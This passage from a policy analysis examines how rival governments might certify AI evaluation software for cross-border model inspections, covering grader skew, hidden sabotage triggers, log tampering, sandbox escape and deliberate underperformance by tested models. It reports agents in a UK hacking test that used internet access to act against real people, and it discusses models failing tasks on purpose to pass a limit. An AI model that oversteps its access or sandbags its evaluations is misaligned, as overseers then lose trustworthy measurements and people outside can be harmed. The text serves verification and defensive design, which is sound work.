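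The main threats are a grader that marks good answers as wrong, a hidden trigger, tampering with the logs after the test, and leaks of the tasks to the host or of the model to the inspectors.

An ordinary protection profile mostly covers attacks by outsiders. A profile for AI testing software would have to treat the software's developer, the host and both governments' agencies as possible attackers. In scoring attack potential, evaluators could not count an attack as harder because it requires knowledge that these insiders already have.

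The list of attackers should also include the model under test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

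Six requirements would cover most of these threats:

| Requirement | Threat | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The framework passes on every task and every answer complete and unaltered | Hidden trigger | Replace the model with a program that returns prepared answers, some of them very long, and compare what it sent with what the grader received |
| The grader gives the marks its published rules require | Skewed grader | Each government marks the same stored answers with a grader it wrote itself, and both investigate every difference |
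| An outsider can recalculate the score from the log, and any change to the log shows | Altered logs | Recalculate the score, then change one character of the log and see whether the check fails |
| The model under test cannot reach anything outside its sandbox | A model that finds the answers, edits the log or goes online | Run a program in the sandbox that tries a list of known escape methods |
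| Only the agreed outputs leave the machine | Leakage | Put marked strings in the tasks and in a dummy model's weights, then search all outputs for them |
| Every installed file comes from source code that both sides have read | Hidden trigger, swapped copy | Each side builds the software separately and compares hashes; evaluators explain any code that no test runs |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. The first would catch a framework that cut off all long answers, but it would miss sabotage triggered by a phrase the evaluators never tried. Protection against sabotage therefore depends mostly on how well both sides read the code.

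Software might pass the isolation test only because a bug in the evaluators' own program made the escape attempt fail. Similarly, Patel points out that a record of an encrypted connection can show that a device refused a request, but not that it refused for the right reason.

Searching for marked strings doesn't work if the software encrypts them before sending them out, so it is safer to limit how much data can leave the machine. A score in whole percentage points has 101 possible values and carries less than 7 bits, which is far too little to smuggle out a model's weights. A full log could hold gigabytes, so it would have to stay in the data centre, in storage that neither side could open alone. Opening it in a dispute would show the host the secret tasks.

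Honest developers break requirements like these all the time. The UK institute also publishes Inspect, a widely used open-source testing framework. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records fixes for the following faults in September and October 2026 alone:

- Two graders gave full marks whenever the correct answer was reduced to an empty string during processing.
- Another marked a multiple-choice answer as wrong if the model had put the letter in bold.
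- Long answers from Google's Gemini models stopped at an output limit that should not have ended them.
- When one task tested several models, the wrong model could do the grading.
- An agent's commands could bypass the recording of the transcript.

These look like ordinary bugs, and the developers found and published them, though the cut-off answers are just what a saboteur would want.

### Task sets, graders and prompts

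The governments would also have to decide which parts of the software the laboratory examines. Patel suggests asking whether the developer can produce evidence for everything inside the boundary. By that test, the prompts belong inside, the grader model belongs inside with reservations, and the task set belongs outside:

| Part | Inside the boundary? | What the certificate would leave uncertified |
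|---|---|---|
| Framework, rule-based graders, sandbox and log tools | Yes | Flaws the evaluators missed |
| Prompts and settings | Yes | Whether other prompts would bring out more of the model's ability |
| Grader model and its marking instructions | Yes, as one fixed file | How it marks answers unlike those in the sample, and whether it contains a trigger |
| Task set | No, but the log records its hash | Whether the tasks are fair, relevant and hard enough |
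| The model under test and the machine it runs on | No | Whether it is the right model, and whether the machine runs what it appears to run |

If the certificate did not cover prompts, anyone could weaken a model's performance without changing the certified software. In the joint exercise, an alternative prompt lowered one model's average score on Intercode from 56.5 to 50.8 percent, and another lowered the other model's from 67.5 to 62.0 percent. Prompts are short enough for experts on both sides to read in an afternoon. But if the certificate covered them, any change of wording would end it.

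Settings need the same treatment, and they can favour one side. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, lowered one model's success rate in the exercise but had little effect on the other's. If two rival governments agreed on a single temperature, it might therefore put one country's models at a disadvantage. Limits on how much a model may write also need checking, since a model that often reaches its limit may not do better with a higher one. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking tasks, one model reached its limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit hardly changed the score.

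It is harder to decide whether the boundary should include a grader model. If the model is outside, a certificate for the software means little, because an unexamined model decides the marks. If it also runs on a company's servers, the company can change it without notice and read every answer. If the model is inside, the laboratory can fix its weights and measure how often it agrees with human markers. Seah and colleagues compared two grader models with human markers in a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private data. They had to rewrite the marking instructions, because the first version listed only ways to fail and some successful outcomes were counted as failures.

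Even then, evaluators can't read a model's weights as they read source code. A grader trained to mark down answers in one language's coding style might still agree with human markers on the whole sample. The profile should therefore require rule-based grading wherever the task allows it. Hacking tasks often do, since the model has to find a secret string, which a simple rule can check.

The reasons for keeping the task set outside the certificate are mainly practical. If a laboratory in the inspected state examined the tasks, the inspecting government would have to assume that the developer might see them too. Each new set of tasks would also need another certificate.

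But leaving the task sets out of the certificate is a large concession, because an inspecting government could choose tasks that make a harmless model look dangerous, and the certified software would report the misleading score accurately. The two governments would need a separate way to approve task sets, which would depend more on the opinion of experts in hacking and AI than on a laboratory's tests.

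### How many tasks it takes to notice a skew

One way to check a foreign laboratory is to repeat its test and compare scores, but scores vary by chance. Suppose a test has 200 independent tasks and the model's true pass rate is 50 percent. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 percentage points. An honest laboratory would usually report something between 43 and 57 percent.

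Now suppose that two laboratories test the same model on separate sets of tasks drawn from one large pool, and that somebody has altered one laboratory's software to lower the score by 2 points. The governments want an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Each laboratory then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 tasks

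Cybench and Intercode have 119 tasks between them. A saboteur who was content with 2 points would be quite safe.

The joint exercise had this problem even with much larger differences. The prompt changes that lowered the Intercode scores by 5 or 6 points had no statistically significant effect in the institutes' main analysis. An institute that had deliberately chosen the worse prompt could have attributed the lower score to chance.

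The governments can reduce the number of tasks needed by giving both laboratories the same ones. Otherwise, one laboratory may record a lower score only because its tasks were harder. With shared tasks, the only informative ones are those that the model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other. If *d* is the share of such tasks, each laboratory needs about 7.85 × (*d* − 0.02²) / 0.02² tasks.

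How much this helps depends on how consistent the model is. In the joint exercise, each model attempted every task ten times. On Intercode, one model had mixed results on 57 percent of the tasks, passing on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49 percent. If, as a rough approximation, a model has an even chance of passing half the tasks and always gets the same result on the rest, two honestly conducted runs would give different results on about a quarter of the tasks.

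| Comparison | Results that differ | Number needed to detect a 2-point skew |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Does not apply | 9,800 tasks per laboratory |
| Same tasks, inconsistent model | 25% | 4,900 tasks |
| Same tasks, fairly consistent model | 10% | 1,950 tasks |
| Same stored answers, two rule-based graders | 2% | 150 answers |

The last row is calculated differently. If the model's answers are already on file and both graders follow the same fixed rules, the grading involves no randomness, so a single disagreement proves that one grader is wrong. If a skewed grader changes 2 percent of the marks, checking 150 answers gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one changed mark. This check takes by far the least effort, but it covers only the grader and would miss faults in how the framework posed the questions.

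Repeated attempts also reduce the number of tasks needed. If both laboratories ran each task ten times, testing the inconsistent model would take only about 490 tasks, provided the skew affected all of them about equally. The total number of attempts would stay the same, but the laboratories would use fewer secret tasks, which are scarcer than computing time. In the joint exercise, however, repetition stopped reducing the uncertainty after about five attempts.

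Better statistical methods can extract slightly more information from the same data. The report NIST AI 800-3 analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a method that also estimates each task's difficulty. The method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches.

A 2-point skew may not matter much, because a good agreement would not depend on whether a model scored 49 or 51 percent. The governments could set the agreed limit some way below the level they fear, so that a saboteur would have to shift the score a long way to hide a dangerous model. Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent takes only about 90 tasks per laboratory, even without pairing.

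### Reference models

The closest equivalent to cryptography's known-answer tests would be to run the testing software on reference models whose behaviour both governments already know.

The simplest reference model is a short program that stands in for an AI model and returns prepared answers, for example correct ones to exactly 100 of the 200 tasks. The testing software must then report 50 percent. Because nothing is random, a general 2-point skew would show up in one run as a score of 48 percent. Each government could write its own stand-in and keep secret which tasks it would fail.

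A stand-in has no abilities, so it cannot show whether the prompts, tools and time limits let a real model use its own. To check this, the governments would need real models with fixed weights as references. Both governments would test each one many times on their own machines and agree on its expected score. Measuring that score to within 2 points takes about 2,400 independent task results. In the data centre, inspectors would run the reference model just before the model in dispute. A score well outside the expected range would mean a fault in the software, the settings or the machine, but would not identify which.

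The governments could also train a capable model to fail the tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Both would know what the model can do with the password, so if the software rated it as harmless without the password, they would learn that their testing can miss deliberate underperformance. This is the only test in the profile that provides evidence about validity.

The nearest precedent is the joint exercise, in which the British, European Union and Australian teams first ran the same two open models with the same settings to check that their set-ups were consistent before varying anything. The teams trusted one another and were looking for accidental differences.

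Reference models would work less well against sabotage. Software with a hidden trigger could recognise a well-known reference model from its answers and score it correctly while mis-scoring others, so each government would have to keep some models secret until the day of the inspection. The reference models would also usually be older and weaker than the model in dispute. A program that correctly scores a model able to solve half the tasks could still mis-score the much longer and more complicated answers of a stronger one.

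### AI testing software and standards in late 2026

No current scheme appears to certify AI testing software, but anyone writing a profile for it would have plenty of existing software, standards and joint tests to draw on.

Inspect is the obvious candidate for a first certificate. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute made Inspect public in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of the most advanced models. Anyone can read the source code, and the package comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. The download page for one release lists a hash for each file, so an inspector can already check whether a copy of that release matches the published files.

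Inspect is difficult to certify because it changes so fast. It had 14 releases in October 2026. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) still labels the software as beta and dates version 0.3.143 to 30 October 2025. A laboratory that began a year-long security evaluation of that version on its release day would have finished just as version 0.3.287 appeared. Some of the changes in between affected scores. For example, one grader began to count repeated words, which the developers warned could raise or lower scores.

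Inspect also depends directly on 41 outside libraries. For nearly all of them it accepts any sufficiently recent version, so two people who install the same release of Inspect a month apart may run different code. A certificate would have to specify the exact version of every library, and the evaluators would have to examine the libraries as well as Inspect.

Inspectors wouldn't need most of this, since many of the changes add support for companies' online services or improve the program that displays logs. A much smaller framework, written to test one model on a sealed machine, would change less often and give evaluators far less to read. The two governments would probably do better to commission one than to certify Inspect as it stands.

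The international standards cover how to test AI, not whether the testing software works. ISO (2025) published Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119, which applies existing software testing standards to AI systems. The Serbian standards institute's website listed Part 3, on verification and validation, as still a draft in February 2026, and Part 7, on red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave), as an early-stage project in April 2025. A laboratory could follow all of these standards and still get wrong scores from a faulty grader.

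American guidance has a similar scope and is voluntary. NIST said in its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", which suggests that anyone writing a profile would have few settled rules to adopt. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how an organisation can design an assessment for its own purposes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes, wrote its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside testers, building on NIST's draft.

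NIST has also started a programme that is closer to what inspectors would need. Wilson (2026) reports that it gives developers' models "blind" data and scores them all in the same way. The first tests involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A government body holds the secret tasks, and the developers accept its scoring. However, they take part voluntarily, and a rival state would have to trust NIST not to choose tasks that suited the United States.

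The institutes ran the joint exercise to improve testing methods and treated the models' scores as secondary. They did not certify the testing software either, and they could not have learned much about it by comparing results, because the three teams in the hacking tests seem to have built their set-up around Inspect. A fault in Inspect would probably have shifted all their scores in the same direction. Two rival governments that wanted to check a framework by comparing results would need a second framework, written by different people.

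The most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of an AI company's safety and security. Its lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Level 1 is current best practice, and Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

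Unlike Common Criteria assurance levels, these levels grade how little an auditor has to trust the company, which is closer to what a rival government wants to know. The testing software would still need its own certificate, since a Level 4 auditor who ran a rigged program would reach the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A certificate for AI testing software could use the same rule. Instead of remaining valid for five years, it might lapse when a reference model's score moved out of the agreed range, or when new models began to solve nearly every task.

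## Whether rival states could accept AI testing software certified abroad

Suppose the two governments had agreed on a protection profile and commissioned a small testing framework to meet it. A laboratory in one country has examined the framework, and that country's certification body has issued a certificate. The other government could rely on the certificate during an inspection if six premises held:

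1. Rivals can agree on written requirements.
2. Laboratories in different states reach the same verdict on the same software.
3. Each state can check the other's laboratories.
4. The examination is deep enough to find deliberate tampering by a state.
5. The copy that runs during an inspection is the certified one.
6. Neither state will invoke an exception when the result matters.

The argument needs all six. For instance, a thorough examination is no use if the host runs a different copy.

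### Agreeing on written requirements

The two governments would take turns inspecting each other's AI models. A loophole that helped one government hide its model would also help its rival, so each has reason to want requirements it could accept both as inspector and as host. CCRA members have worked together for years to write protection profiles, the documents that set such requirements, and China already uses the Common Criteria.

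The two states' roles may not be equal, though. If one country's models are well ahead, inspectors will spend most of their time in its data centres. That country will worry mainly about leaks, and its rival mainly about accurate scores. These concerns conflict over how much to log, since a fuller log makes a score easier to check but reveals more about the model. Graders that use machine learning are also difficult to certify. Patel doubts that anyone knows what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state, because its behaviour is learned and cannot be written out as a list.

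The governments could avoid much of this by writing requirements only for the framework and for graders that follow fixed rules. They would still have to settle who may open the logs.

Official talks between the United States and China have not got this far. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary said in November that it had begun. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A government can send such a warning without letting anyone test its models, so a successful alert system would be little evidence that the two countries could agree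 on a test.

The CCRA's record supports this premise for ordinary security requirements, but its members have never had to write requirements for a product that one member would use to inspect another.

### Reaching the same verdict

Recognition spares a company a second examination, so the CCRA produces very little evidence about whether a second laboratory would have agreed with the first.

Much of the work on a testing framework can follow a script, which gives some reason for optimism. Two laboratories that feed the same prepared answers into the same program should get identical output, and any difference would mean that one of them had made a mistake.

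But scripts leave gaps. Patel writes that evaluators can easily test a network device that receives connections, because they control the other end. A device that has to start the connection is much harder to test, and evaluators have sometimes had to copy their tools onto it. As a result, coverage "quietly thins where the work is hardest", and the certificate does not record this. Two laboratories could therefore both pass a framework after doing very different amounts of work. The CCRA's members seem to have had a similar worry when they lowered the recognition ceiling in 2014.

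The governments could measure the problem by sending each laboratory programs with planted triggers. A laboratory that catches a share *p* of such triggers will find all of *n* triggers with probability *p*^*n*. If it finds all 20 in a test, the governments can be 95 percent confident that *p* is at least

0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

To be equally confident that it catches 95 percent of triggers like these, they would need 59 of them and no misses.

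Nobody has made such a comparison between rivals. The closest example is the joint testing by the international network of AI institutes, which does not include China. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the paper found no later one. The institutes were also testing AI models, not the testing software.

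On the CCRA's record, then, this premise is plausible for scripted tests and doubtful for anything that depends on an evaluator's judgement.

### Checking the other side's laboratories

CCRA members let foreign experts read confidential files during a shadow certification, and rival states' laboratories take the same proficiency tests in chemical weapons analysis. AI testing software should be easier to open to foreign inspectors than most products. If the framework's source code is public and the secret tasks are kept outside the laboratory, a visiting inspector will find few valuable secrets there.

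A host state may still fear visiting inspectors. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials saw AI safety talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that might well wonder whether American laboratory inspectors were seeking the same insight.

A laboratory's obedience to its government is a harder problem than secrecy. Planted triggers can show that a laboratory is able to find sabotage, but not that it would report sabotage by its own government. That government could describe its trigger to the staff and order them to overlook it, and the laboratory would still score full marks in every blind test.

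Such an order does require people to keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, proposes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways to check compliance. Both need fairly little preparation, but Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear, partly because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. In a small laboratory, two people might be enough to hide a finding, so it would be unwise to rely on one of them reporting it.

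The CCRA's record supports checking certifiers' competence, as long as the state concerned consents. It provides no evidence on whether certifiers would obey their own governments against a rival, because no two hostile members both issue certificates.

### Finding sabotage by a state

A purpose-built framework might be short enough for experts to read in full. At a fairly careful pace of 200 lines an hour, one person could read 5,000 lines in 25 hours. Ten people could do this independently for the price of a modest security evaluation. Its libraries would take longer to read, but the governments could use as few of them as possible.

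However, evaluators can read code without understanding it. Those who could read Infineon's library missed the EUCLEAK weakness through about 80 evaluations, though nobody had tried to hide it. Prescribed tests would not make up for this. Patel points out that evaluators work through them one requirement at a time and seldom try combinations. A saboteur could make a trigger depend on several ordinary events that rarely coincide, such as a long answer, a particular tool and a retry after an error. Twenty such events can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

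The best approach is probably to rely less on finding the trigger in advance. Each government could write a small program that records what the model sent, what the grader received and what the framework sent back. If the framework cut an answer short, the records would differ, even if every evaluator had missed the code responsible. This would not catch everything. For example, a sandbox that slowed the model until it ran out of time might leave all the messages intact.

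The CCRA's record does not support this premise. Its highest assurance level does not cover the strongest attackers, and no public study has measured how often its laboratories catch deliberate sabotage.

### Running the certified copy

If each government builds the software itself and both get the same hash, an inspector can check the installed copy in minutes.

Patel's account of laboratory work suggests that a laboratory may not test exactly the software it certifies. Some requirements concern failures that nobody can provoke from outside, such as a broken source of randomness. To test these, the vendor may supply a special build with a way to cause the failure, which differs slightly from the product on sale. An inspector could then match the hash of the certified version and still be running software that nobody had tested in quite that form. The governments should therefore require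 test controls to be built into the framework and certify it with those controls included.

The host's control over the machine is a bigger obstacle, because Scher and Thiergart doubt how well existing chips would withstand attack by a state. Baker and colleagues list related problems that still need research, including how to check that a scanned chip matches its published design. They also propose small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure.

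Random selection, an old idea in arms control, would help in the meantime. Suppose the host supplies ten identical machines before anyone loads a model. The inspectors choose one at random for the test and take three others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged *k* of the ten, the probability that the inspectors use a rigged machine and dismantle only honest ones is

(*k*/10) × C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(9, 3)

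where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three machines from *n*. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it about a 13 percent chance. That assumes the inspectors would recognise a rigged machine when they took it apart.

The CCRA does little to ensure that the installed product is the certified one. It leaves that to the buyer, which is reasonable when the buyer owns the machine.

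### Accepting an unwelcome result

The CCRA's record is most discouraging on whether rival states could accept testing software certified abroad. Its members may refuse a certificate under national law, decline it for classified uses or withdraw from the arrangement by written notice, and a state hosting an AI inspection could plausibly do any of these.

Rivals might co-operate more under a stricter agreement. A host that turns inspectors away can expect the same treatment when it inspects others. Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement can define a refusal to co-operate as a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation has a similar presumption. An innocent state would then have a strong reason to accept an inconvenient test.

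A guilty state might still refuse, because a bad result would remove the doubt that a refusal leaves. It could cite real military secrets as its reason, and its allies might believe it. Binding treaties have the same weakness. North Korea expelled inspectors and soon afterward, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The governments cannot remove this option, but they can make it less attractive. A notice period longer than an inspection would prevent a state from leaving the week before one. They could also agree in advance which outputs inspectors may see, so that a host could not later claim that they were secret. If the host still withheld them, the other side would at least know that this was a refusal and not a technical disagreement.

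### What writers on AI agreements propose

No published proposal appears to apply the CCRA to AI testing software. Several writers have suggested parts of such a system, though mostly for other purposes.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for certificates. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The organization would check whether a country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator dealt with AI companies. Other states would ban imports of products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and might also refuse to export specialised chips to it.

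This plan resembles the CCRA's checks on certification bodies, because in both systems outsiders examine the supervisor, and the supervisor examines individual products. Trager and colleagues see this as a benefit because an advanced AI company would not have to show its secrets to foreigners. But it also makes the plan a poor fit for governments that distrust each other's regulators. If a regulator overlooked a dangerous model on its government's orders, the international body would have to detect that from the outside.

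Trager and colleagues expect some states to see the organisation's monitoring as a chance to learn about a rival's best companies. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the leading states share an interest in keeping weapons from everyone else. They limit the plan to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to be slower.

The proposed enforcement method is more useful here. States would write the trade restrictions into their own laws, possibly as a condition of certification, so punishment would be automatic unless someone intervened. The CCRA has nothing comparable. The threat would probably work better on countries that depend on foreign AI markets than on the United States and China, which already restrict technology trade with each other.

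Baker and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a state may be determined to cheat. They treat confirming the results of model tests as one part of verification. They describe six layers of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, should be enough to verify compliance on its own.

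A certificate for testing software would matter less in such a system, because a false score would have to agree with several other kinds of evidence. But software also has to analyse the intercepted traffic and sensor readings, and the paper calls for "mutually vetted" devices. Somebody would have to vet those devices, so they would raise the problem of certification again. Baker and colleagues also expect the layers based on chips and devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School took the broadly similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, though some would first need new hardware.

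The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report led by two people from Chinese institutions and one from Cambridge, recommends that countries begin with joint testing and exchanges of methods, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". That order makes sense because, as the report notes, the same model can produce different conclusions under different benchmarks. Its survey of 24 countries found that more than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international standards and sharing test protocols, but fewer than 30 percent had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

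The Common Criteria show the same pattern. The World Internet Conference's proposal, however, concerns the results of model tests and leaves out military AI. It does not address who would certify the software that produced the results.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes making certification a unifying layer for AI rules and extending existing accreditation networks to AI, to help companies that face conflicting requirements in different countries. Its timetable for governments puts cross-border integration three to five years after the start, which seems optimistic even for friendly states.

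### Four designs

The rival governments could extend the CCRA, write a stricter arrangement of their own, run a joint validation body, or each certify the same software. In this table, the "inspecting state" relies on the software to test its rival's model.

| Design | Whom the inspecting state must trust | What the states disclose | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended CCRA | The rival's laboratory and certification body | Public documents, and full files during assessments | Months to years for each certificate, after a slow admission | A state quietly declines a certificate |
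| Compulsory cross-inspection, no security exception | Its own inspectors, provided they see the real files | Source code, laboratory records and access to staff | Slow at first, but inspectors can look into a dispute within days | A state openly refuses entry |
| Joint validation body | Its own officials, and the laboratories they supervise | The full report, to both governments | As slow as the more reluctant government | The two sides deadlock |
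| Certification by both rivals | Its own laboratory | Source code and build tools, to both governments | As slow as the slower laboratory, for every update | One side withholds its certificate, or finds a flaw and keeps it secret |

The one real attraction of extending the CCRA is access to third countries. Singapore, India and Malaysia all issue certificates and are outside NATO, so two rivals might both accept a laboratory in one of them. But each rival would worry that the other had put pressure on the laboratory. Two further obstacles are that China would have to be admitted and that the CCRA recognizes certificates only up to a low assurance level.

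Compulsory cross-inspection would do the most to fix the CCRA's weaknesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspected state cannot refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment. No member is known to have demanded one, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. The governments should therefore schedule most visits in advance, so that one state can inspect another without accusing it.

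A joint body gives both rivals the same evidence, but they lack the close alliance behind the US-Canadian programme, so they would probably agree only when neither had much to lose.

Certification by both rivals requires the least trust of any design. The inspecting state must do all the certification work itself, but it does not need foreign laboratories to be honest or to share its standards, so this design does not depend on two of the six premises.

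Two certificates give less than twice the protection of one. Suppose each laboratory catches 60 percent of hidden flaws, and the laboratories' misses are independent. Together they would catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent, of accidental flaws. But the host's laboratory would not report a flaw that the host's government had planted, so the chance of catching that flaw would be only 60 percent. The host's certificate is mainly useful for assuring the host that the software will not leak the model's weights.

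All four designs have trouble keeping up with AI. One way to save time is to fix the length of the examination. France and Germany each have a scheme that does this, and the two schemes are covered by a mutual recognition agreement. The French scheme normally gives a laboratory about 25 working days, plus ten if the product contains cryptography. Under the agreement, published by ANSSI, the participants still "plan to" build trust in each other's technical judgement, so a faster examination has not removed the need for that trust. A deadline would suit a small framework, though a saboteur would know how long the trigger had to stay hidden.

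Patel also raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces new versions and examining only a sample of them. That might work for a cloud company, but rival states would also suspect the people who run the process, so each side would want to see every version.

A small framework that both rivals certify, combined with a right to inspect the machine and the stored records, looks most promising. A government could then accept software written in its rival's territory. Each government would rely on its own certificate, so this would not really be mutual recognition.

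### One disputed score in each design

Suppose an agreement forbids any model that can solve more than 30 percent of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Inspectors from State A test a model in State B, and it solves 44 tasks, or 22 percent. State A's intelligence service has obtained an internal report in which the developer puts the model's score on similar tasks at 41 percent.

Chance cannot explain the gap. If the true rate were 41 percent, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so a score of 22 percent would be more than five standard errors too low. The framework might have cut answers short, the model might have failed on purpose, or the internal report might describe easier conditions or be forged. We assume here that the framework contains a trigger planted by State B.

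Under an extended CCRA, State B's laboratory has certified the framework, and State A asks to see the evaluation technical report. The developer refuses to release it, as the rules allow. After negotiations fail, the Management Committee records its findings, but it cannot order a new test. State A stops recognising the certificate. State B points out that the software was certified and the score was legal. State A can't publish its best evidence without exposing its source, and the trigger stays in place.

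Under compulsory cross-inspection, State A's experts enter the laboratory in State B the following week. They rebuild the framework and confirm that the installed copy matches. They then compare the model's stored answers with what the grader received, and find that many answers reached the grader with their endings missing. State B calls it a bug. State A may never be able to prove otherwise, but the agreement entitles it to a second test with corrected software regardless. If State B had refused entry, that would have been a clear breach, and State A could have responded to it.

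**Joint validation body.** State A's officials can start work at once because they already have the source code and the laboratory's full report. They find the shortened answers and propose to withdraw the validation. State B's officials reply that both sides approved a limit on answer length. The outcome depends on a withdrawal rule that the governments should have written beforehand. If both states must agree to withdraw a validation, State B can keep the faulty software in use. But if either can act alone, State B could have withdrawn the validation the day before an inspection it feared. A better rule would automatically suspend the validation whenever the two sides' records of an answer differed, and require a retest with a spare framework that both had already approved.

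**Certification by both rivals.** State A's own laboratory passed this framework, so State A cannot blame State B's laboratory. It can re-examine the code without permission, but it needs State B's co-operation to open the stored answers. If the agreement guarantees that co-operation, State A can find the trigger, withdraw its certificate and wait for a version that both sides will certify. This could take weeks, during which the developer might release the model. The agreement would therefore have to forbid release while a dispute was open, and set a time limit on disputes so that a false alarm could not delay a rival's product indefinitely.

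Suppose instead that the framework was sound and the model had failed the tasks on purpose. The stored answers and the hashes would match, and experts from both countries would find nothing wrong with the code. Under each of these designs, State A would have a valid certificate, an accurate record of a misleading score, and an intelligence report that it could not publish.
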